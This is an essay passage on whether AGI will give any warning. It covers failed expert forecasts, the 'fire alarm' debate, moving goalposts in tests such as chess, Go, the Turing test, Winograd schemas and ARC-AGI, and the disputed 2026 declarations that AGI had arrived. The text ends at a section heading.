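In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother Orville that people wouldn't fly for fifty years. The brothers flew in December 1903. Wilbur told this story in a speech in France in November 1908 and added that he had avoided predictions ever since. But in January of that year he had written to an engineer friend, in *Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute*, that he still believed anyone else would need at least five years to solve the problem of flight independently. He noted with some satisfaction that his French rivals had promised two years earlier to surpass him within three months, and hadn't. Twelve days after the letter, Henri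 Farman flew a one-kilometre circuit near Paris, and in July 1909 Louis Blériot flew across the English Channel. The independence of the French work is debatable, but some of the best-informed people in the world had predicted progress in flight wrongly, some too early and some too late.

The second example is the physicist Ernest Rutherford. In September 1933 he said that anyone expecting a source of power from the transformation of atoms was "talking moonshine", according to the report in *The Times* reproduced by Today in Science History. Yudkowsky describes this as a remark about nuclear fission, but nobody discovered fission until the end of 1938. Rutherford was talking about firing protons at atoms with a new accelerator. The physics blog Backreaction (2011) calls his view perfectly reasonable in that context, because the method takes far more energy than it could ever give back. Newspapers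 made the remark sound broader. Ashburton Guardian's *Splitting the Atom* (1933) applies it to the hope of releasing "the mighty energy of nature" in general. According to Science News' *Atomic Anatomy*, Rutherford understood how much energy the nucleus held and feared that people might release it before they had learned to live in peace.

Rutherford's remark still misled people who took it as a forecast about atomic power, since the first self-sustaining chain reaction came nine years later. But the physicist Leo Szilard recalled that the newspaper report of the remark annoyed him and set him thinking, and that this led him to the idea of a chain reaction.

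The third story also comes from Szilard. He recalled that early in 1939 Enrico Fermi called a chain reaction in uranium a remote possibility, and when a colleague asked what "remote" meant, Fermi said ten per cent. Yudkowsky reports this as 90% confidence that it was impossible. Physicists did not yet know whether a splitting uranium atom releases neutrons that could split others. Within weeks, experiments at Columbia, some of them Fermi's own, showed that it does. In March Fermi was briefing the US Navy, and in December 1942 he directed the first chain reaction. He gave the event a 10% chance and revised quickly when the evidence came in, so he is a poor example of an expert who couldn't see it coming. Yudkowsky also recalled that Fermi said in 1940 that useful power was fifty years away, but admitted that he had lost the source.

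A bigger problem with the list is how its examples were chosen. People collect the cases where an expert said "not soon" and turned out to be wrong. They leave out the skeptics who were right, such as anyone who rejected the physicist Homi Bhabha's 1955 prediction that scientists would learn to control fusion energy within two decades. They also leave out the experts who did see a breakthrough coming, as Szilard did.

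The strength of an expert's "not soon" as evidence depends on how often experts say it when the breakthrough is far off and how often they say it when it is near. Suppose they say it 95% of the time when the breakthrough is decades away. If they also say it 80% of the time when it is five years away, the likelihood ratio is about 1.2 and their opinion is almost no evidence. If they say it only 30% of the time when it is five years away, the ratio is about 3 and their opinion is useful evidence. Three anecdotes can show that experts sometimes say "not soon" when a breakthrough is near, but not whether the rate is closer to 30% or 80%.

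Yudkowsky had better evidence from a conference panel, where eminent AI researchers were agreeing that AGI was far off. He asked them for the least impressive thing they were very confident AI couldn't do within two years. Someone who knows what AI won't do in thirty years ought to find that question easy, but the panel fell silent and then gave two tentative answers. One was a robot that could put away the dishes without breaking them, and the other was a score of 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas, sentences in which working out what a pronoun refers to takes common sense. The Winograd forecast held, but only just, because the best systems scored about 90% by the end of 2019.

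### The adviser who always says no

A simpler reason experts might say "not soon" whatever they see is that this answer is usually right. Scott Alexander described this in a 2022 essay, "Heuristics That Almost Always Work", on his blog Astral Codex Ten. One of his characters is a security guard who checks every noise and always finds that it was the wind. Eventually he stops checking. He is still right 99.9% of the time, but the shop could replace him with a rock with "THERE ARE NO ROBBERS" written on it.

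In another of the stories, a queen rules an island with a volcano that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of erupting each year. Some of her advisers study the lava honestly. Others secretly belong to a cult that consults a rock with "the volcano is not erupting" written on it. She punishes the honest ones for their false alarms and promotes the cultists. When the volcano erupts five hundred years later, all her successor's advisers are cultists.

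The queen's mistake is easy to make, as some invented numbers show. Suppose an honest adviser raises the alarm in half of the years when an eruption is coming and in 2% of the others. Her alarm is strong evidence, because it multiplies the odds of an eruption by 25. But eruptions are so rare that it raises the probability only from 0.1% to about 2.4%, and she gives about forty false alarms for every true one. The cultist never gives a false alarm. His forecasts have a likelihood ratio of exactly 1, so they provide no evidence, yet there is a 61% chance (0.999 to the power of 500) that the volcano stays quiet for all five hundred years and his record remains perfect.

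Alexander also warned against counting such people more than once. If you are 99.9% sure that nothing will happen, and several experts tell you they have looked into it and agree, you may become 99.999% sure. But if they were all using the same rule as you, you should have stayed at 99.9%.

The rule is still right almost every time, and most claims that an invention will change everything are false. Alexander's point implies that the opinion of an adviser who would have said "no" whatever happened should count for nothing, as should that of one who has predicted AGI within five years every year since 1990. It gives no reason to think AGI is near. Many people who forecast AGI today differ from the cultists because they have changed their forecasts by years or decades as AI improved.

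### Do people need an alarm?

Katja Grace, who led the surveys of AI researchers, replied to Yudkowsky in "Beyond fire alarms" (2021). She doubted that there is much of an alarm for anything, including fires, and didn't claim that there would be one for AGI.

Real alarms often fail to overcome the passivity that Latane and Darley described. A filmed rerun of their experiment added a ringing smoke alarm, and the person surrounded by calm actors still stayed in the room. In another filmed test, people waited for instructions, then moved quickly when a person in a vest told them to go. *Pedestrian behavior during evacuation from road tunnel in smoke condition* reports that passengers on a bus in a tunnel stayed in their seats when they saw smoke gather around them, and even after a siren started. The first nine got up only after a recorded voice told them to leave.

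Grace thinks fire alarms often work because an authority has decided in advance that people must leave when they ring, and will make trouble for anyone who stays. Sometimes they work because the noise is unbearable or because it wakes people up. An alarm can also give a nervous person something to point to besides their own fear. She thinks evidence about AI already does some of this, since it is easier to say "have you seen what this model can do?" than "AI seems scary to me".

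Grace also thinks that groups normally respond to danger gradually. One person asks whether anyone else can smell something, another says they can, and a third gets up to look. Neither the response to ozone depletion nor the precautions on genetic engineering needed one event that convinced everybody. Worry about the ozone layer began with a few scientists, and several countries banned the chemicals responsible after the US National Academy of Sciences backed the theory in 1976. Genetic engineers met in 1975 to agree on precautions after a few of them raised concerns, though opposition lasted until the end.

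She also doesn't think fear of looking frightened is the main obstacle. She finds it as hard as showing fear to wear a cape in public, or to tell a group on its way to a Japanese restaurant that an Italian one would suit everyone better. She suspects people in the smoke-filled room would also find it hard to get up if hundred-dollar bills were falling past the window. In all these cases, the awkwardness of doing something different from everyone else holds people back. Once a group of people is worried, joining them can be comfortable. Many fears spread on very little evidence, which would be odd if shame reliably suppressed them.

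Grace and Yudkowsky draw different conclusions from the missing alarm. He thinks that things will look roughly as uncertain as they do now until very near the end, so you may as well act now. She thinks that the evidence will keep changing, and that you should follow it while correcting for the influence of the people around you. Forecasts and measurements since 2020 support her view, because people who follow AI closely have changed their views a great deal since 2017. Yudkowsky's worry about timing still holds, because concern can grow steadily and still come too late for the necessary preparations. Grace says in a footnote that she suspects this will happen with AI.

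She also observes that people have to build fire alarms, and that those who want one for AGI could build it by choosing measurable thresholds in advance and getting an authority to say what must happen when AI reaches them.

### The alarms that people have tried to ring

The first attempt to raise an alarm after Grace's reply lasted a few days. In April 2022 Google announced PaLM, a large language model, and a user of the forum LessWrong estimated a more than 30% chance that extremely dangerous AI was three to seven years away. In the post, now titled *[RETRACTED] It’s time for EA leadership to pull the short-timelines fire alarm* (2022), the user asked the leaders of effective altruism, a movement that funds much work on AI risk, to switch to public campaigning. On 10 April the user withdrew the call, describing it as "rash and ill-conceived".

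Shame played some part in this, since the author apologised to everyone. But the people who replied were mostly sympathetic, and many were also worried. One objected that the post contained no plan. Another feared that an alarm would succeed and governments would respond with hasty, badly designed rules. Nobody in the discussion could say what people should do after an alarm, whereas an office worker who hears a fire alarm knows where the exit is.

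ChatGPT came out in November 2022. *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?* recounts that some people thought it had some features of an alarm, because it made the public notice AI and many more people then turned to AI safety. In March 2023 an open letter called on laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, but no leading company paused, and Elon Musk, who had signed, announced his own AI company that July. In May the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic joined prominent scientists in signing a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

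Governments did respond. In November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration at Bletchley Park in England that acknowledged that AI could cause catastrophic harm. Britain and the United States set up institutes to test AI models, and President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful ones to share the results of their safety tests with the government. In May 2024, sixteen companies promised to say in advance what level of risk would make them hold a model back, which is close to the kind of alarm Grace wanted people to build.

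Much of this agreement didn't last. President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office in January 2025, and the following month the American and British governments refused to sign the declaration at the Paris AI summit. Also in January, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that rivalled the best American ones, apparently at a much lower cost. Trump called it a wake-up call, meaning that American companies needed to compete harder, so people can agree that an event is a warning and still respond to it in opposite ways.

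The signs that AI scientists once said would persuade them haven't produced agreement either. Chatbots now hold sensible conversations. Claude writes most of Anthropic's code, although the company's researchers still find plenty of things difficult. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in January 2025 that his company was confident it knew how to build AGI. METR's estimate of the acceleration at Anthropic changed some forecasts, but outsiders couldn't see most of the evidence and had to trust METR's account of it.

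So Yudkowsky's central prediction has held up, because nothing so far has convinced everyone. He also imagined, as an illustration rather than a forecast, that the signs might become blatant enough to make it respectable to say that AGI was ten or fifteen years off, but only in the last couple of years or months before it came. In May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped to make today's neural networks possible, said that AI might surpass people in 5 to 20 years, and he was far from alone. More than three years have passed since then, so unless the people who declared in 2026 that AGI had arrived are right, respectable opinion shifted earlier than Yudkowsky imagined, and without an alarm.

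## Have the tests of machine intelligence been moved, and was that justified?

Chess, Go and conversation each once seemed to require general intelligence. Machines have since met the standards set for all three, and each time many people concluded that the achievement meant less than they had expected. AI enthusiasts call this moving the goalposts, which means changing what counts as success after someone has met or missed the original test. Enthusiasts also do this, mostly after a date they predicted has passed.

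The computer scientist Larry Tesler noticed the first habit around 1970. People usually quote him as saying that artificial intelligence is whatever hasn't been done yet, but he writes in his *CV* that he actually said "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet". Others have since named the habit the *AI effect*. When IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in May 1997, somebody on an academic mailing list said it didn't use AI, and an AI researcher begged the members not to take the victory away from the field. DeRose (1997) agreed with the researcher in *Deep Blue, human intelligence and AI* and called the problem "hardly new".

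If intelligence meant whatever machines can't do, no machine could ever be intelligent, and nobody could refute the claim that AGI is far away. Hardly anyone defends that definition openly, but in 1968 the AI researcher Seymour Papert suspected that many people were attached to that conclusion whatever the evidence. In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, he complained that people praised Dreyfus, a philosopher and the best-known early critic of AI, because they liked his conclusions, and didn't care whether his arguments were good.

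Still, dropping a test can be the right response to evidence. Deep Blue could only play chess, so it was far more sensible to conclude that chess doesn't require general intelligence than that Deep Blue had it.

### Telling a revision from an excuse

The philosopher Imre Lakatos proposed a way to judge such changes in 1970. He observed that scientists rarely abandon a theory when one prediction fails. They protect its central idea and adjust the assumptions around it, as Le Verrier did when he saved Newton's theory by proposing an unseen planet. Lakatos called a series of adjustments *progressive* if it leads to new predictions and some of them come true, and *degenerating* if it only explains results already known.

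The same standard applies to tests of intelligence. A new test is a fair revision if its proposer explains why the old one didn't measure general intelligence and that explanation leads to a new prediction that could fail. A change that only accommodates the old test's result is an evasion.

Lakatos warned that the verdict can take a long time. The chemist William Prout suggested in 1815 that the atomic weights of pure elements are whole numbers. Chlorine, at about 35.5, seemed to refute this for a century, until chemists learned that it is a mixture of atoms with weights close to 35 and 37. A sceptic who seems to be making excuses about AI could also turn out to be right.

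### Chess and Go

In the early decades of AI, optimists and sceptics both believed that playing great chess was tied to general intelligence. Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, quotes a history in which the field's founders thought that understanding great chess would mean understanding the core of human thought, and expected both to come soon. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter also thought the two went together, and concluded that no program that could only play chess would ever beat everyone. In a passage from his 1979 book, which Davis recalls in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, Hofstadter wrote that programs that good would be "programs of general intelligence" and might turn down a game because they were bored with chess and preferred to talk about poetry.

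In February 1996 Deep Blue won a game against the world champion, Garry Kasparov, though it lost the match. In an article reprinted in The Spokesman-Review as *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows*, Hofstadter said he used to think chess required thought and now realised it didn't. He now placed the boundary at music and literature, which he thought required a soul, and said he would find it terrible if a computer produced them at an artistic level.

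Hofstadter's revision was fair. He had a good explanation for it, since Deep Blue, as Davis pointed out, couldn't have said what checkmate is. He had also committed himself to a test that a machine might pass. When chatbots began to write fluent prose and verse, he didn't look for a new test. In *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on Deep Learning and AI*, a transcript of a 2023 interview, he describes his terror of "an oncoming tsunami" and says he thinks about it every day.

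Davis's defence of Hofstadter was weaker. Davis called the chess prediction "thoroughly disproved", but argued that the match had proved Hofstadter right in a deeper sense, because Kasparov won by stepping back from the moves to find the computer's weaknesses. He added that this point would stand even if a later program won, and one did the next year. The match wasn't a test of Hofstadter's theory if a defeat for Kasparov couldn't have counted against it.

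Others, such as the philosopher John Searle, hadn't changed their position. Searle compared Deep Blue to a pocket calculator and said that human intelligence requires consciousness. He had held that view for years, but no performance by a machine could have changed his mind. Drew McDermott, an AI researcher who admitted that he had expected computers to need many more years, accepted that Deep Blue wasn't intelligent but thought the usual argument for this was faulty. In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?* he wrote that denying that it thinks about chess is like denying that an aeroplane flies because it doesn't flap its wings. Hofstadter had used the same comparison a year earlier to argue that a machine could play well without thinking.

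Deep Blue examined about 200 million chess positions a second. If that explained its success, computers should do badly at a game with too many positions to search. The New York Times' *To Test a Powerful Computer, Play an Ancient Game* (1997) proposed Go as a test. A chess player has about 35 legal moves and a Go player about 200, so looking four moves ahead means about 1.5 million positions in chess and 1.6 billion in Go. David Fotland, who wrote one of the strongest Go programs, called brute-force search "completely and utterly worthless" for Go. According to the article, a computer's victory over a human champion would be a sign that AI was "truly beginning to become as good as the real thing". The astrophysicist Piet Hut thought such a victory might take a hundred years or longer.

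In March 2016, 19 years after Deep Blue's chess victory, Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one. It combined search with neural networks that had learned to recognise strong positions. Faster search alone had never been enough to beat the best Go players, so the critics were right about why Deep Blue won and that the same method would fail at Go. In Lakatos's terms, the move from chess to Go was progressive. The critics were wrong about how long Go would take and what winning would mean.

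After AlphaGo's victory, the computer scientist Michael Littman argued, in Scientific American's *Why a Machine Defeating a Human Does Not Signal the Apocalypse*, that machines would probably beat people at any task with a precisely specified goal. A specialised tool wins because it has nothing the task doesn't need, just as a hoe digs better than a hand. Demis Hassabis, co-founder of DeepMind, which built AlphaGo, agreed that Go had been a convenient target. Slashdot's *Artificial General Intelligence is Nowhere Close To Being a Reality* quotes him in 2018 calling board games "quite easy in some ways", because a computer can easily learn what each move will do.

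Littman's explanation predicted that AI would master well-specified tasks sooner than vague ones, and that it would do so through specialised tools. The first prediction has held up, and AI that excels at clear problems was still losing money running a café in 2026. The second has fared poorly, because the machines that now lead in programming and mathematics are general-purpose language models.

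Later evidence also supported the view that the Go victory had proved less than it seemed to. Marcus's *David beats Go-liath* reports that in 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, beat a top Go program in 14 of 15 games. Pelrine used a strategy that researchers had found by training another program to look for weaknesses. Few would have guessed in 1997 that a program could be better than every professional and still have such a weakness.

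### The Turing test

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Turing thought the question "Can machines think?" too vague to discuss, so he replaced it with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman and tries to work out which is which. Then a machine takes the man's place, and the question becomes whether the interrogator will be wrong as often as before.

Turing saw that his imitation game could be unfair to a machine that thinks in its own way but is bad at pretending to be a person. He called this objection very strong, but said it needn't trouble anyone if a machine did play well. So he treated passing as enough to show that a machine can think, but didn't treat failing as proof that it can't. He separately predicted that in about fifty years, an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after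 five minutes of questioning.

Many researchers rejected the Turing test long before any machine passed it. In *Turing Test Considered Harmful*, Hayes argued in 1995 that passing it was not a sensible goal and that pursuing it was hurting the field. Marcus (2017), a psychologist and prominent critic of today's AI methods, wrote that a machine could pass "for the wrong reasons" by fooling people for a few minutes. He and others had proposed replacements, including one, described in Nautilus, in which a robot would follow written instructions to build furniture with a human teammate. Mark Riedl told MIT Technology Review that he thought setting any single boundary for intelligence was futile. These critics did not change their standards when a machine passed, because they had already explained why passing wouldn't settle much.

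Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), ran Turing's game with three participants. When they told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to adopt a particular kind of persona, interrogators picked it as the human 73% of the time. The interrogators were right only 27% of the time, far below Turing's 70% threshold, so his forecast came true about 25 years late. Without the instruction, the models tested didn't pass reliably.

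Others then called for a harder version. *A Rigorous Turing Test* (2025) points out that five minutes split between two conversations gives the interrogator little evidence. When researchers extended the game to fifteen minutes, some models still passed, but the interrogators' accuracy rose towards 50%. Another group tried the three-player game and got the opposite result to Jones and Bergen. By 2026 researchers were also studying a *personal* version, in which a machine imitates a specific individual. *Who are you?* (2026) summarizes the results so far.

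Asking for a longer Turing test is reasonable, because it tests Marcus's claim that machines can only fool people briefly. It becomes an evasion if nobody ever says how long would be enough. Anyone who cited chatbots' failure at the test as evidence that AGI was distant should count a pass as at least weak evidence against that view.

### Tests of common sense

In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, Dreyfus (1965) sorted intelligent activities into four groups. He thought computers could handle the first two, simple association and simple formal problems. They could handle the third, which included chess, Go and difficult mathematics, only "to a small extent". He called the fourth, which included everyday language and its translation, "totally intractable", because a word's meaning depends on its context and the context's meaning depends on the words.

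Hector Levesque turned that problem into a test in 2011, using the Winograd schemas that came up when Yudkowsky questioned his panel of researchers. One schema is "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", and the task is to say what "it" refers to. Changing "big" to "small" changes the answer, and grammar doesn't settle it in either version. In 2012, Levesque, Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern claimed that anything answering such questions correctly would very probably be doing what we would call thinking in a person.

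Language models all but mastered the Winograd sentences in 2019. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, a later paper by Davis, Morgenstern, Marcus and others, accepted that machines had beaten the test but not that they had acquired common sense. Keisuke Sakaguchi's group had already offered a testable explanation in 2019. They suspected that the models were exploiting accidental patterns in the sentences, so they built WinoGrande, a much larger collection with many of those patterns filtered out. People scored 94% on it, while the best models scored at most 79%.

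That prediction was correct, and it made the revision defensible for a while. Then GPT-4 scored 87.5% on WinoGrande in 2023. A sceptic whose argument relied on the accidental patterns should then have become less confident, instead of just moving on to another set of sentences.

Dreyfus's boundary has held up less well than his forecasts. He was right that the programs of his day would stall, and Muehlhauser thinks he would probably have found the critique persuasive at the time. But Dreyfus also said that progress on language would have to wait for computers "of an entirely different sort", and neural networks run on ordinary digital computers. This weakens the possible defence that he was attacking programs that followed explicit rules, while today's models learn from examples.

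### The ARC-AGI puzzles

In his 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*, François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, gave the most thorough explanation of why the earlier tests had failed. He argued that skill at any one task is weak evidence of intelligence, because developers can produce it with enough data and training. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills, given what it already knows. Each puzzle in his test, now called ARC-AGI, shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. Every puzzle uses a different rule, so memorising old puzzles shouldn't help much.

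Chollet wrote that no existing machine-learning method seemed able to tackle the ARC-AGI test, and for about five years the best systems stayed well below human performance. In December 2024 an early version of OpenAI's o3 scored 76%, or 88% when it used far more computing power. Chollet replied that passing the test didn't amount to AGI, and that o3 still failed some very easy puzzles. He also predicted that the next version, ARC-AGI-2, might hold o3 below 30%, while a smart person could score over 95% without training. Without that prediction, his reply could easily have been an excuse. The released o3, a weaker system than the one he had tested, scored 3% on ARC-AGI-2.

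Few people on either side have taken such a clear risk when a machine passed their test. Chollet also gave a stopping point, saying that people would know AGI had arrived when nobody could think of tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI.

His later tests have lasted less well. By November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, had released ARC-AGI-3 that March. In this version, the solver explores small interactive worlds without instructions. At the time, people could solve all of them and the best models scored under 1%. Eight months later, Astra scored 100% with a set-up adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one.

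If the foundation can't devise another test that is easy for people and hard for AI, Chollet would have to say, by his own rule, that AGI is here. But the rule may be too strict. People and machines have different weaknesses, so somebody might always find a puzzle that a machine can't solve, even if the machine does nearly every job better than a person.

### Mathematics

In 1957 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within ten years a computer would "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem". In 1960 the researcher Herbert Gelernter wrote that hardly any expert would dispute that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory by 1963. A leading scientist had praised Gelernter's program for finding a proof about isosceles triangles that the greatest mathematicians had missed for 2,000 years, but Dreyfus found that Pappus of Alexandria had published it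 around the year 300.

Many people still judged chatbots by whether they could make original discoveries. In 2023 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Anthropic's Dario Amodei why models that had memorised so much human knowledge hadn't made a single new connection that led to a discovery. Few people would ask that now. The result on distances between points in May 2026 was followed in November by a proof, found with AI, of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. On December 2 Anthropic posted a five-page paper by its model Claude that settled the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about infinite-dimensional spaces. The blog *Matemáticas y sus fronteras* reported that proof-checking software had accepted a formal version.

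So Simon's second forecast has come true, nearly six decades after its deadline. In some cases AI supplied the ideas as well as the labour. Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a long-sought algorithm for finding the cheapest way to connect a network. They wrote that AI had generated the main ideas and that their own part was to verify, simplify and clarify them.

People got used to this quickly. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote on his blog in November that one new AI-assisted theorem would have been among the top results of 2025, and that he had almost forgotten it within days.

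The usual reason for discounting these results is that AI learns fastest where a computer can check the answer. People gave that reason before the results arrived. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Dwarkesh Patel described AI companies as training models on outcomes that a computer can verify, and doubted that this would produce something that learns as people do. If the reason is right, AI should stay much weaker at work nobody can check automatically, and METR's November results on such work fit that prediction so far.

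That makes discounting the proofs a fair revision, but only for someone who will change their mind if AI also becomes good at work that can't be checked. The older claim that machines can only recombine what people already know still fails, so anyone who expected AGI late because of it needs a different reason.

### Missed dates and looser definitions

In 1957 Simon also predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, a computer would write music that critics found beautiful, and most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs. The economics blog Conversable Economist's *1957 When Machines That Think Learn and Create Arrived* (2020) remarks on how extreme these expectations were for such well-informed people. Two years before the deadline, Dreyfus reported that Simon's chess program had lost to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves, and that Simon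 and his colleagues had kept quiet about its defeats.

Simon's chess forecast came true thirty years late. In 1996 he said he had expected a program that knew which moves to ignore, as people do, and hadn't understood that brute force would work. He admitted and explained his mistake, which many forecasters don't do, but he also insisted that Deep Blue was thinking.

Marvin Minsky, another of the field's founders, wrote in 1967 that within a generation the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". Mitchell (2023), in *How do we know how smart AI systems are?*, counts a generation as thirty years and finds him clearly too optimistic. A 1970 article in *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, but the quote is probably wrong. He denied saying it, and the article contains other plain errors,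 such as calling Alan Turing "Ronald".

The mathematician I. J. Good's forecasts show how a near date can slide. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take about twenty years, or until 1979. In 1962 he predicted that such machines would cause an explosion of progress in 1978. By 1970 he expected a machine far beyond any human mind around 1994, give or take ten years. Many computer scientists were also optimistic. In a 1972 survey of 67 of them, 59% expected machines with adult human intelligence within fifty years, or by 2022. In 1993 the writer Vernor Vinge predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years.

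Many of the early researchers learned from their failures. Muehlhauser found that after about 1973 few experts talked about human-level AI as a medium-term prospect. But some replaced a bad forecast with one that could hardly fail. In 1981 Minsky quoted with approval an estimate by John McCarthy, who named the field, that a truly intelligent machine could take "four to 400 years", a range extending beyond the lifetime of anyone then alive.

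Another way to save the claim that AGI is near is to loosen the definition. In October 2023 the AI researchers Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* that people would one day recognise the chatbots of the time, flaws and all, as the first real examples of AGI. In December 2024 an OpenAI engineer, Vahid Kazemi, wrote that the company had already achieved AGI because its models were better than most people at most tasks. His definition dropped two requirements in OpenAI's charter, high autonomy and economically valuable work.

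Both claims can be defended on their own terms, but they matter only if something new follows from them. People cared about AGI because they expected it to do most of the world's work or greatly speed up science. If someone announces AGI and none of this happens, they are still using the term but have abandoned the forecast, which is what Lakatos meant by degeneration. The declarations of September 2026 raise the same problem.

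### Are the tests easier than the work?

Patel's essay makes the best case for moving the goalposts. He writes that if he had seen Google's Gemini 3 in 2020, he would have been certain that it could automate half of all knowledge work. AI companies have since solved what he took to be the remaining obstacles, such as general understanding and reasoning, but knowledge workers still have their jobs. He says it is rational to admit that there is more to intelligence and labour than he had realised. He defines AGI as AI that can completely automate 95% of knowledge-work jobs, and takes the modest revenue of AI companies as proof that it isn't here.

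Patel also rejects the idea that firms aren't spending trillions of dollars on AI because they are slow to adopt new technology. Firms hire people all the time, although hiring is risky and newcomers take months to learn the job. An AI that worked like a skilled employee would be easier to take on, since it could read all the company's files in minutes. He concludes that AI must be missing something, and he thinks it is mainly the ability to learn on the job.

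Patel's argument starts well by Lakatos's standard, because he explains why the old tests misled him and makes forecasts that could fail. He expects that by 2030 AI companies will have made significant progress on learning from experience and will earn hundreds of billions of dollars, but will not have automated all knowledge work. However, he also predicts that he will then say AGI still needs "X, Y, and Z", and if he can choose what those are after seeing the results, he can fit his view to any result.

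AI companies' revenue has already grown faster than he seems to have expected. He estimated that it was 10,000 times less than AGI would earn. In May 2026, Anthropic's revenue was $47 billion a year, about 400 times less than $20 trillion, a cautious estimate of the world's knowledge-work wages. If the companies' revenue passes several hundred billion dollars well before 2030, he will have to explain why AI became useful sooner than he predicted.

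The history of chess and Go shows that people are bad at judging both which abilities are sufficient for general intelligence and which are necessary for a given achievement. Hofstadter thought a chess champion would need general intelligence, and many people in October 2025 thought useful coding agents would need to learn on the job. If Patel was wrong in 2020 about what would be enough, he could be wrong now about what is still missing.

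The strongest reply to him concerns the speed at which the tests have fallen.

| Test | Proposed | Passed | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing test | 1950 | 2025 | 75 years |
| Chess championship | 1957 | 1997 | 40 years |
| Go, as the successor to chess | 1997 | 2016 | 19 years |
| Winograd's sentences | 2011 | 2019 | 8 years |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | 2024 | 5 years |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | By November 2026 | Under 2 years |
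| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | November 2026, with an adapted set-up | 8 months |

An enthusiast can argue that, even if every revision was justified, a sceptic who has to find a new test every few months should worry more than one whose test lasts for decades. The trend towards shorter-lived tests is partly an illusion, because the table includes only tests that machines have passed. It omits tests such as running a profitable shop, and a test proposed in 2026 can appear only if machines passed it within months. But Sarma and colleagues provide other evidence for the trend, reporting that leading benchmarks often become too easy within two years of release.

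AI can pass Patel's own test only by automating nearly all knowledge work, so no model will pass it early. That makes the test a good definition of AGI but a poor guide to when people should start preparing, because a pass would come too late to warn them. A sceptic who wants to give earlier warning would have to name specific tasks now, and say which of them would change their mind if a model could do it next year.

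## Did AGI arrive in 2026, and who could say?

Only the arrival of AGI would conclusively refute the claim that AGI is not near. During 2026, several prominent people announced that it had arrived or probably had, while others who had seen the same models said it hadn't. The year is therefore a good test of whether people would recognise AGI if it arrived.

### The declarations

In February, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) published *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* in *Nature*, and their answer was yes. The four academics, who include a philosopher and a linguist, started from a common informal definition of AGI as a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. They rejected requirements that no individual person meets. Erika Johnson's summary for the University of California lists perfect knowledge, mastery of every field and superhuman ability among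 these.

Chen and colleagues looked for evidence in tiers of increasing difficulty rather than proposing a single test. They think we judge other people this way. The lowest tier is basic literacy and conversation. The next is gold-medal performance at olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields and competent practical reasoning. The highest is revolutionary scientific discovery, which few people achieve. They thought the best language models had reached the first two tiers, and the mathematical results of the following autumn are reasonable evidence that those models have reached part of the third.

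Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, first declared in March that AGI had been achieved. The podcaster Lex Fridman had offered him an unusual definition of AGI, an AI that could start a technology company and grow it to a value of a billion dollars. Fridman asked whether that might take 5 to 20 years. Kahn (2026) reports in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’* that Huang thought it was already possible, and added that Fridman hadn't said the company must stay that valuable. Later in the conversation, Huang put the chance that 100,000 AI agents could build Nvidia at zero.

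OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3. Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) quotes the company's president, Greg Brockman, as telling journalists it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". He expected people to look back in a couple of years and date the creation of AGI to about that time. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, he suggested that the model they credit might be the previous one, Astra or the next one.

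Three days after the release, Huang wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". According to Fortune (2026), he credited Astra, which had trained on 100,000 Nvidia chips, and deleted an earlier post that said 300,000. TNW's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) reports that on the same day OpenAI's own chief scientist called for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns.

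Gary Marcus answered Huang within hours. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* quotes his complaint that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions" and was trying to settle a scientific question "by corporate fiat". Marcus also asked whether Huang had a financial incentive, which he did, since his company sells AI chips.

A more basic problem is that Huang's two declarations contradict each other. If AGI had already arrived in March, it couldn't arrive in September, so he must have changed his definition in between or never had one. Someone who will announce AGI under whatever definition is available would probably have announced it whether or not Astra was special, so his announcement is little evidence either way (its likelihood ratio is close to 1). Brockman's version is also hard to prove wrong, in his case because it covers three models, one of which didn't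 exist yet.

### What Astra had actually done

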